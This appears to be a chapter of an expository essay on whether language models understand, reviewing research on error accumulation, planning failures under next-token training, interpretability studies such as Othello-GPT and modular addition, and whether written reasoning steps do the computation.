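If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of making no errors falls from 37% over 100 steps to 0.004% over 1,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this argument the snowballing criticism in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). They also criticize next-token training, but they think this argument misses the main problem because it assumes that the model is nearly always right about the next step. If it is, a program around the model could check for errors, go back and try again.

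Repair changes the result a great deal. If a system catches and fixes a share r of its errors, the rate that matters is ε(1 − r):

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 61% |
| 99% | 90% |

The result also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose a model makes no errors on 19 problems out of 20 and gets a fifth of the steps wrong on the other one. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes 95% of the problems, however long they are. The formula also counts any departure from a single correct text as an error. But a theorem can be proved in many ways, and writing "thus" where the textbook has "hence" doesn't make a proof wrong.

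LeCun's argument still has force, because longer tasks require a system to fix a larger share of its errors. To keep the 61% chance over 10,000 steps, a system has to fix 99.5% of them. Whether it can depends on how it finds them. If a program crashes, any model that runs it can see that there is an error. In an essay on contract law, the model may have to find the error by rereading, and the misunderstanding that caused the error may also cause the model to miss it. Error accumulation is therefore a reason to expect models to do worse on long tasks without a reliable check, but it doesn't establish a fixed length beyond which they must fail.

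### A task on which next-token training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan themselves object that next-token training can fail to produce a good next-token predictor. They demonstrate this with a puzzle so easy that the failure is surprising.

A star-shaped map has five separate paths leading out from the centre, each with ten places on it. The model receives a shuffled list of the links between neighbouring places, plus the names of the centre and of a goal at the end of one path, and must write out the path from the centre to the goal. A person would start at the goal and trace the links back to the centre, since only one link leads inward from each place, and then reverse the result to get the answer.

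During training, the network predicts each token of the answer after seeing the true tokens that came before it, a method called teacher forcing. Once it has seen the first place on the correct path, it can find the next by following the only link that leads outward from there, and it can repeat this step all the way to the goal. The network therefore learns to fit nine of the ten tokens without computing where the path leads. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was watching its trainer for a sign to stop.

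That leaves the first step on the path, where the network has five options and no earlier correct step to follow. To choose correctly, it has to trace the whole path back from the goal. A network that can trace only half the path still has to guess, so its loss doesn't fall until it can trace nearly all of it. Predicting the other nine tokens would have trained the network to learn about the path as a whole, but the cheat already makes them easy to predict.

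The trained model therefore picks one of the five paths at random and follows it perfectly, usually to the wrong end. Its loss is ln 5 (1.61 nats) on the first token and almost zero on the others, an average of 0.16 per token. It predicts 92% of next tokens correctly but solves only 20% of the puzzles. Bachmann and Nagarajan found this kind of failure in transformers and in Mamba, which has a different design, even though the test puzzles were the same kind as the training puzzles.

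They conclude that no program around the model can compensate for the model's failure to learn a plan. This is too pessimistic for five paths, because a program could reject wrong endings and rerun the model until it produced the right path. But a task with ten such choices in a row, and no feedback until the end, would have nearly 10 million (5¹⁰) combinations.

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how an early mistake leads to others when a model in use has to build on its own tokens. The paper thus connects this failure with LeCun's worry, but the cause lies in training.

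Changing the training can help. Bachmann and Nagarajan had some success training the model to predict several future tokens without seeing the true earlier part of the answer, which makes the cheat impossible. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this didn't work consistently but added to the evidence that teacher forcing is to blame.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens in harder tasks that require looking ahead, such as writing stories. An author may decide who the murderer is before writing the first page, while the model sees only the finished pages in order. But the puzzle hides its solution more completely than most human writing does. If the training answers traced the path backward from the goal before giving the final answer, each token would be easy to look up, and ordinary next-token training would have no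 hard step to learn. The experiment is good evidence that next-token training on finished answers is insufficient, but not that language models are a dead end, since the remedies all keep a language model and change what it trains on or how.

### A proof that learning is intractable

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues published a more sweeping argument in 2024. They claim to have proved that learning from data cannot produce a human-like mind in any feasible amount of time.

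Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem concerns an engineer who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution of situations paired with human behaviour. She wants a learning method that turns these samples into a program whose behaviour is human-like noticeably more often than chance. The method must also be tractable, meaning roughly that its running time may grow like n² or n³ with the size n of the situations, but not like 2ⁿ. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰. They argue that any such method could also solve another learning problem, which computer scientists have proved to be about as hard as a large family of famously hard problems. On this argument, the engineer's method can exist only if those problems have tractable solutions, which almost nobody believes.

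Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof doesn't establish what the abstract claims. The abstract and informal introduction are about human behaviour, but the proof in the appendix allows pairs of situation and behaviour from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. It therefore shows at most that no tractable method works for all such distributions, including ones built to be as hard as possible.

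Data compression is similar. A simple counting argument shows that no program can shorten every file, yet gzip shortens almost any English text because English is full of repetition. Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. People learn it from one another within a few years, which would be strange if it were as hard to learn as the worst case.

Repairing the proof would require defining human-like behaviour precisely enough to show that it is among the hard cases. It would also require considering which patterns a particular learning system picks up easily, since a method that fails on most distributions may still work on human behaviour. Guerzhoy thinks these are fundamental barriers to such proofs. He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

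Existing models don't refute the theorem, although their answers resemble human ones far more often than they would by chance. The theorem is about how the required resources grow as situations become more complex, so success with situations of any particular size is compatible with it. For the same reason, even a repaired version wouldn't establish whether the requirements become impossible to meet at the size of a conversation, a career or something much larger than either.

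### Language and thought in the brain

A different argument begins with the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko's work on language in the brain. In a 2024 article in Nature, Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued that language is mainly a tool for communication and that people don't need it for most kinds of thought. In brain scans, a particular network of regions responds strongly when people read sentences, but little or not at all when they do arithmetic or solve logic puzzles. Some patients with severe damage to these regions can hardly produce or understand a sentence but can still do sums, play chess and work out what someone else believes. Conversely, some people with serious intellectual disabilities speak fluently.

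Sceptics infer that a language model has only the language part of a mind. The findings do undermine one argument against this view, because if fluency and reasoning depend on different systems in people, a machine's fluency is poor evidence that it can reason. Early chatbots and GPT-2 also showed this by writing grammatical nonsense.

But the findings don't imply that a system trained on text can learn only what the brain's language network does. That network helps a mathematician put her proof into words, but other parts of her brain worked the proof out. The steps of the proof are in the text, and a model that had mastered English grammar but knew no mathematics would predict them badly. So training on text rewards a model for learning more than language.

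The brain might still be a guide to design. If people keep language and reasoning in separate systems, engineers might do better to connect a language model to something else that plans or calculates. Marcus proposes something similar, with the language model as one component. Gradient descent might also produce separate parts for language and reasoning inside a single network, without anyone designing them. Piantadosi evidently sees no conflict between the findings and machine understanding, since he and Felix Hill have defended that possibility.

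## What has been found inside trained models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can record every number a language model computes on the way to its next token, change any of those numbers, and let the computation continue. This lets them test claims about how the model produces its text. But their results bear on whether the model understands only if there is some standard for which mechanisms count as understanding.

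### Understanding defined by mechanism

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) offers such a standard. It starts from an idea common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts or instances connect, and then describes what would connect them inside a network.

In their scheme, conceptual understanding requires a single internal feature that responds to a thing however it is described. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge.

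State-of-the-world understanding requires an internal model of the facts, which may need updating as the text goes on. Principled understanding requires a compact procedure that gives the right answer for a class of cases, rather than memorised cases.

All of this rests on the view that understanding means having the right internal model, which doesn't require felt experience or a link to the things words stand for. Beckmann and Queloz also warn that finding such a mechanism doesn't show that the model usually relies on it. A large network has room for many mechanisms, and compact procedures run alongside memorised passages and crude shortcuts in what they call a "motley mix". They suggest asking which mechanisms produced a particular answer, since the same model may understand one problem and use a shortcut on the next.

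### Reading a variable and changing it

Suppose that a network reads the moves of a board game and someone wants to know whether it keeps track of the board. A layer's activity on a given input is a list of numbers, x. A researcher collects such lists from many games, labels each with the true state of one square, and trains a small separate program, called a probe, to predict the label from x. The simplest kind is a linear probe. It learns a list of weights w and a number b, computes

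w · x + b

and reports that the square is occupied if the result is positive.

A successful probe shows that x contains the information, but the network might not use it. A powerful enough probe might also work out the board itself from traces of the moves. To guard against this, researchers keep the probe simple and also run it on a network with random weights, to see how much it can extract from an untrained network.

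To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers keep the input the same, change x until the probe gives a different state for the square, and let the later layers run. If the output changes to fit the altered board, the network was using that part of its activity to choose a move.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc may change colour several times in a game, a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

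Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal Othello moves. It was never given the rules or shown a board. It saw only 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, much as Bender and Koller's octopus saw messages but never the islands. In new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It can't have done this by memorising games, because a copy trained without any of the games that start with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

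The best probe Li and colleagues trained got the state of a square wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. But that probe was nonlinear, and the error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, explains why. Li and colleagues had trained their probes to classify discs as black or white, but the network represents each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent, which determines whether a move is legal. A linear probe can recover this almost perfectly, so the earlier probe is unlikely to have computed the board state itself.

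Li and colleagues then edited the network's activity to change the colour it represented for one disc, in 2,000 test positions. If the edit had had no effect, the network's list of legal moves would have averaged about 2.6 errors per position, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. The actual averages were 0.12 for boards that can arise in a real game and 0.06 for boards that can't. The second result is more impressive because no training game could have contained such a board.

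The finding holds for more than one model design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

The network works out the board in a less tidy way. With only eight layers, it cannot replay a long game one move at a time, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a version with a single layer. According to Beckmann and Queloz, later research found many local rules, such as one that updates certain squares only after a move at A4 when particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network track how late in the game it is and favour moves that are common at that stage. Near the end, the network seems to rely less on its internal board.

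Othello-GPT therefore has and uses a world model, but builds it from a patchwork of rules. The world it models is also tiny, with 64 squares and no hidden information. Beckmann and Queloz compare Othello-GPT to the fruit fly in biology and caution against assuming that a network could model the wider world in the same way.

### Addition on a circle

The clearest case of a network replacing memorised answers with a general procedure comes from arithmetic. Nanda and another group of colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round after 112 as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. They trained it on only some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

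A model trained on addition at first memorised the sums it had seen and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". The training penalised large weights, and without that penalty the jump didn't happen.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It places each number a on a circle, using the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. It can then add two numbers by combining their rotations:

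cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, it uses these values to compute

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The network does this for five values of k and adds up the results, so the score for c is

S(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a+b−c)), with every αₖ greater than 0.

A cosine is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of full turns. If c is the right answer, a+b−c is 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. Because 113 is prime, any other c from 0 to 112 makes every cosine less than 1. The right answer therefore always gets the highest score.

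One circle would be enough in principle, but the right answer would barely outscore the closest wrong ones. With k = 1, the right answer to 55 + 71, which is 13, scores 1, while 12 and 14 both score 0.998. With k = 2 alone, the closest wrong answers are 69 and 70, which also score 0.998. Several circles together separate the answers more widely, because a wrong answer that scores well on one usually scores badly on another. If k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, for example, and all five count equally, 13 scores 5 and no other answer scores above 2.6.

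Nanda and colleagues disabled parts of the network at different stages of training to see how this replaced memorisation. They found that the circular procedure had been forming while the network still seemed only to be memorising. Accuracy on new sums jumped late in the process, as the weight penalty removed the memorised answers. By Beckmann and Queloz's standard, this is principled understanding, though of a very small subject. It is also an example of what Gwern expected prediction to produce, because the procedure replaced a table that took up more room.

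### Hidden steps in Claude

In 2025, Anthropic traced some of the computations in a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reports that the results included hidden multi-step reasoning and the planning of poems. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered Sacramento. The model also chose the rhyme for a line of verse before writing the line, and when the researchers suppressed that rhyme, it wrote a line that ended with a different one.

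In July 2026, Anthropic published a larger study of more recent models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how much, on average across a thousand passages, a small change in a layer's activity would alter the model's chance of producing each word, now or later in the text. This gives a direction in the layer's activity for every word in the vocabulary. Researchers can use these directions to list the words the model is disposed to say at some point, even if it never says them.

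When Claude is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears on this list before Claude answers 8, though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. They tried such swaps on 50 questions that each had one unstated step. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

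Swapping the unspoken animal took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it to get the answer. This makes it less likely that the animal swap altered the answer directly, as it could have if the direction for "spider" contained a trace of "8". Intermediate results also appear in order in longer chains. As Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list one after another in successive layers.

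Planned rhymes also affect the words before them. After "The soldier marched into the night", Claude ended its next line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the ending became "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the choice of "coming". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model trained to predict one token can't look beyond it. Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle showed that next-token training can fail to teach planning, but evidently it sometimes succeeds.

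The word directions account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. The researchers also located each unspoken step by a different method and split its representation into the part along these directions and the rest. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the rest, which was much larger, changed it in 28%. When they blocked the rest from affecting the word directions in later layers, that figure fell to 6%.

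Much of what the model does doesn't depend on this small set of directions. When the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while Claude was processing a Spanish passage, it said the language was French, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, they suppressed the most active word directions. Accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to near zero, but the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

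In its plain-language summary, Anthropic says the model lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". This overstates the evidence, which is lower scores on some of fourteen tasks. A more informative result is that suppression changed most predictions in ordinary text much less than it changed answers to the hidden-step questions. This fits the detective novel example, where working out the plot improves only a small share of the predictions.

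The study's method finds only concepts that have a one-token name. When researchers exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another across a range of questions, the answer changed as predicted in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. The other exchanges may have failed because the method is crude, or because the model reached those answers some other way. Anthropic was also studying its own products, though it has invited comments from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, and others can apply the method to open models. Still, the successful exchanges are strong evidence that current models sometimes reason through steps they don't write down.

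### Good directions from a wrong map

Other experiments found far less structure than the models' performance suggested. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models gave valid directions for new trips almost every time. They also passed the usual tests for a world model, including a probe for the taxi's current position.

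Vafa and colleagues added a test of consistency. A model with a coherent map should allow the same onward routes after any two routes that lead to the same intersection, and different onward routes after two that lead to different intersections. The taxi models often failed both parts of this test. The researchers also drew the map implied by a model's directions, and it contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers above other streets.

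The errors mattered when some streets were closed and the model had to find detours, which a driver with a correct map could do. Vafa told MIT's news office that closing just 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

The models did better when trained on random wanderings than on sensible routes. Efficient routes seldom show what lies down a wrong turning, so learning this probably does little to improve the predictions of a model trained on them. The pattern is similar in Othello, where a network trained on expert games predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for one trained on random games, though the expert-game network also had far fewer games to learn from. Human writing resembles the efficient routes because it consists mostly of things people thought worth saying. Newman makes a similar complaint, that models train on finished work and seldom on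 failed attempts.

In 2025, Vafa and a partly different group studied planetary orbits. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted new paths well. Then they trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for the simplest formula that fitted its outputs. Newton's law says that the force is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

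where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The formula they found made no physical sense, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

This is a counterexample to the strong form of Sutskever's claim, that a good predictor must discover the hidden laws that generated its data. It is weaker evidence that the model learned nothing general. Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes and timing of their orbits, decades before Newton explained them. A network could lower its loss in the same way, and the task did not reward it for representing force. The same study found a similar shortcut in Othello, where a network further trained to draw the whole board often drew it wrongly but still got the legal next moves right.

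The taxi and orbit models were much smaller than commercial ones, and each learned from a single kind of data. A large language model is also trained on physics textbooks, so it has another way to learn Newton's law. The experiments still show that a model can predict accurately, and even yield a successful probe, while its representation of what produced the data is incoherent.

### Arithmetic by partial rules

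Ordinary addition in language models falls somewhere between the circle and the taxi map. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 without any single part of the network carrying out the method children learn at school. One part estimates that the sum is around 92, another computes that its last digit is 5, and a third computes that its last two digits are 95.

These tricks fit together, though some people call them a bag of tricks. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer is 95, because that is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. In general, the last digit determines the answer if the estimate is off by less than 5, so a rough estimate and an exact last digit together amount to a correct way of adding. The circular procedure also combines several computations, each of which alone would barely separate the right answer from the next best one. The difference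 between a principle and a collection of partial rules is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how many rules there are and how wide a range of cases they handle together. A rough estimate that works for two-digit numbers may be too far off for eight-digit ones.

Partial rules can also conflict. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that follows the logical form of an argument. But the models are less likely to accept a valid argument when its statements are implausible, such as "apples are vegetations and vegetations are institutions", than when they are plausible, such as "apples are edible fruits". Other mechanisms respond to plausibility and can override the logical circuit. People show the same bias, although they can learn to set it aside.

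Jack Merullo and colleagues partly separated memorization from reasoning in a model by distinguishing weights that matter across many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. When they removed the second kind, the model largely lost its ability to recite passages word for word and to answer factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given. At least some of the model's reasoning therefore doesn't consist of reciting what it has read.

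### What the mixture does to premise (2)

If premise (2) means only that a system can match the product of human understanding without the human process, the evidence supports it. The network adds 55 and 71 by multiplying cosines, which people don't do, but it is still adding, and it correctly answers sums that were not in its training data. To support (3), that good text is no evidence of understanding, a sceptic needs systems that match the product without any process that could be called understanding.

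Block's table was such a system, but it was too large to build. Ordinary training produced the taxi model, which gave nearly perfect directions even though its map of the streets was wrong. If understanding a city's streets requires a coherent map of them, the model is a real case of good output without understanding, and it supports premise (2) better than the thought experiments do.

It supports (3) only for tests that resemble the training data. The good directions were weak evidence of a good map because the test trips were like the training trips, so a model with a bad map could pass too. Closing a few streets was enough to tell the two apart, without anyone looking inside the network. Beckmann and Queloz say that even broad success in behaviour can't reveal whether a model relies on unifying principles or on many shortcuts. This is true of success on familiar problems, but it seems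 too pessimistic about tests that remove what the shortcuts depend on, which can reveal a great deal.

(3) has no single answer for large language models. When Claude says how many legs a spider has, the exchange with "ant" is good evidence that it reached the answer through a representation of the animal. When it recites a famous speech, the words are evidence only of memory. A fluent paragraph may contain both kinds of text, and reading it often isn't enough to tell which parts were produced from memory and which through such representations.

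### Whether critics accept internal structure as understanding

Findings like these can't answer some critics' objections. Searle held that no formal process is enough for understanding, and a board state inside a network is another formal structure. Bender and Koller define understanding as working out what a speaker wants to convey about something outside language. Othello-GPT's internal board has the right structure, but nothing connects it to any particular board in the world, and nobody was trying to tell the network anything.

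Beckmann and Queloz answer part of this. They accept that a feature need not represent a bridge just because it is active when the bridge is mentioned. But on several philosophical theories, it does represent the bridge if the system uses it to deal with bridges and a history of selection gave it that function. Training selects features for their effect on predictions, so a feature can have a function and fail to perform it, as when Claude described itself as the bridge. This is a reasonable account of how an internal state could be about something, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks the function must involve seeing or crossing bridges.

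The findings are harder to dismiss for critics who care about mechanism. Block thought that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it processes information, and by that standard the circular procedure is very different from his lookup table. Piantadosi and Hill had said that meaning depends on how a model's internal states relate to each other, and researchers can now examine some of those relations. Freeborn's definition requires an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction, which Othello-GPT seems to have and the taxi model lacks.

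Other critics accept that the structure is there but describe it as something less than understanding. Beckmann and Queloz cite Melanie Mitchell, who calls it heuristics, François Chollet, who calls it program templates, and Subbarao Kambhampati, who calls it procedural knowledge. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a template for modular addition captures what all the sums have in common, which is enough for one kind of understanding. They call this kind crystallised, because training produced the procedure and then fixed it in the weights. They distinguish it from fluid understanding, the ability to find a new principle for a new kind of problem. Nothing about the addition network suggests that it could do that. Chollet's objection is mainly about this ability, so he could accept every finding about what training leaves in a network and still object.

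## Whether written reasoning steps do the reasoning

When Claude computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the intermediate results appeared in successive layers of the network. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can do this way, because every forward pass goes through the same number of layers, however long the problem is. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so if each step takes one layer, it can't do 500 sequential steps in one pass. Writing down intermediate results avoids this limit, because the model runs another full pass for each token it writes.

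Written steps can therefore be useful computation. The claims that they accurately report how the model reached its answer and that good steps are evidence of understanding each need their own evidence, though people often assume both.

### Parity and the dodecahedron

Suppose a model has to say whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, a property called parity. It can go through the string from left to right, writing 1 whenever the count so far is odd and 0 whenever it is even:

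| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written symbol | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last symbol is 1, so the count is odd. Each symbol depends only on the previous symbol and the next bit, so the same rule works for a string of any length.

Without writing, the network could combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 3 rounds for 8 bits, 10 for 1,000 and 20 for a million, so a network with a fixed number of layers can only handle strings up to a certain length this way. For parity, though, attention can average over the whole string at once to get the share of 1s, and later layers can in principle work out from this whether the count is odd. This requires precision, because 500 and 501 ones in 1,000 bits give averages of 0.500 and 0.501 but opposite answers.

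Nobody knows of a similar shortcut for some problems in which order matters. A regular dodecahedron, a solid with twelve identical faces, fits into a matching mould in 60 different positions. Suppose a model is given a list of n turns, each from one of these positions to another, and must work out where the solid ends up. Counting how often each turn occurs isn't enough, because doing two turns in the opposite order usually gives a different result. With written steps, the problem is as simple as parity, since the model only has to write the position after each turn. But most complexity theorists believe a conjecture which implies that no transformer, whatever its weights, can solve the problem in one pass for every n.

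### How power grows with the length of the chain

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of written steps. They compared it with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. If TIME(t) is the set of problems a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the set a transformer can solve by writing t tokens before its answer, then, ignoring logarithmic factors,

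TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where n is the length of the input. The left side holds because each written token can record one step of the machine, and attention can look back through the tokens to find what the machine last wrote at a given place on its tape. The right side holds because an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer without taking much longer. On standard conjectures, the results are:

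| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Solve only problems that a fixed number of parallel stages can solve |
| About log n | Little more |
| About n | Follow any fixed set of rules for updating a state, as with the dodecahedron |
| About n² | Also find out whether a network of one-way links contains a route between two points |
| Any fixed power of n | Solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

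For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, so a few lines of written reasoning add almost nothing in theory, while a few pages can add a lot.

The proofs that steps help assume an idealised form of attention, a slight change to the standard design, and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a similar result by another group for networks with fixed precision. Like the universal approximation theorem, these results show that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them.

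### Learning when the text supplies the steps

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved a theorem that does cover training, even for predictors much simpler than transformers. A linear predictor scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the earlier tokens and picks the token with the highest score. It can't compute the parity of two bits, a and b, in one step, because no weighted sum separates the cases where exactly one of them is 1 from the rest. With two steps, it can first write c, which is 1 if a + b is at least 2 and 0 otherwise, and then answer "odd" if a + b − 2c is at least 1.

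Any efficient computer program consists of a manageable number of small steps like these. Malach proved that for every function a Turing machine can compute efficiently, some set of training text would let a linear next-token predictor efficiently learn to approximate it. Learning is easy because the text shows the result of every step, so the predictor can learn each step as a separate small problem.

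Malach illustrates the difference with a harder version of parity, in which only some of the n bits count and the learner must find out which. If the training examples contain only strings and final answers, gradient descent methods can need a number of steps that grows like 2ⁿ, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 bits. Adding roughly log n intermediate results to each example makes the problem easy.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains the intermediate steps of a procedure that already computes the function. In the proof, Malach gets this text by running such a procedure, and he accepts that in practice it might be hard or even impossible to obtain. He also remarks that if some computer program could achieve AGI, a simple next-token predictor could in theory do so too, given the right data. But that data would be a record of the program's intermediate steps, which is hard to get without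 the program. The theorem doesn't cover training on human writing instead, because, as Newman complained, human writing mostly leaves out the process.

Still, the theorem refutes the argument that next-token prediction is too simple a task to teach complicated reasoning. Malach also trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention to multiply four-digit numbers, using text that spelled out every step. The network got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, compared with a published figure of 5.3% for GPT-4.

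### Mazes solved with the wrong working

Correct steps in the training text help, but this may not be because they are correct. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The standard search algorithm A* solves a maze by repeatedly exploring the square with the lowest total of distance travelled to reach it and estimated distance left. The researchers logged every square that A* added to its list of squares to explore or finished with, and used this log as the written reasoning.

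They then trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model saw only solutions, another saw each maze's log before its solution, and a third saw a log from a different maze before each correct solution. On 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, they did as follows:

| Training text | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid log |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | No logs |
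| Correct logs and solutions | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Swapped logs and correct solutions | 83.3% | 0% |

The model trained on swapped logs wrote a log that didn't fit the maze it was given, then usually solved the maze anyway. On one unfamiliar kind of maze, with open chambers and loops, it solved 11.7%, while the model trained on correct logs solved none. Fine-tuning a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters gave largely similar results.

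Even a model trained on correct logs didn't always need a valid log to solve a maze. In a separate test, the researchers trained such a model on fewer mazes, then gave it mazes that needed longer searches than any it had trained on. It solved 16.2% of the hardest group, and only about half of those solutions came with a valid log.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper from the same group (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), argues that calling such text "reasoning" or "thinking" is a dangerous metaphor, because it confuses people about what the models are and how to use them. The maze experiment supports part of this argument, because it shows that a model can benefit from writing steps that don't describe how it solves the problem.

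The result is weaker evidence that models usually work without relying on their logs. The model with swapped logs never had a useful log, so it had to learn to solve mazes without one. In another experiment, the researchers swapped only some of the logs, and accuracy fell at first and recovered only when the swapped share became large. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. But accuracy would also fall at first if a model trained mostly on correct logs had been relying on them.

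### Dots in place of words

One possible explanation of the maze result is that extra tokens let the network do more computation, whatever their content. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested the most extreme case by replacing the written steps with dots. The model's main task was to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, ignoring carries. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. A list of 12 numbers has 220 possible triples.

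A four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters got 66% of the 12-item lists right when it had to answer immediately, which was close to chance. With a row of dots before the answer, it got 100%. The dots help because the network computes a separate vector for each one in every layer. One dot's vector can hold the sum of the first and second items, another's can hold the sum of the first and third, and the next layer can check all these sums against the remaining items at the same time.

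To teach the model to do this, Pfau and colleagues had to mix the dots with training examples containing written-out sums that the network could compute in parallel. When they trained on dots alone, or on examples in which later steps depended on earlier results, the dots generally didn't help. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did no better with dots on ordinary test questions.

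Some larger models now gain from filler text without being trained to use it. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and the model's answer. On small systems of equations, this raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and of Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. The gain was much smaller on some other tasks. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

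The researchers then replaced DeepSeek V3's internal activity at the dots for one system of equations with its activity at the dots for another. This changed the answer in about 35% of trials. The model gave the other system's answer in only 6% of trials, but that answer typically rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The activity at the dots therefore carried specific results, even though the dots meant nothing to a reader.

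### When the steps are needed

A thousand dots give the network a thousand more places to compute in parallel, but unlike a written result, a dot can't carry a result from one pass to the next, because it is the same whatever the network has worked out. Pfau and colleagues note that even with many dots, a transformer can't solve problems outside the class it is limited to when it answers immediately.

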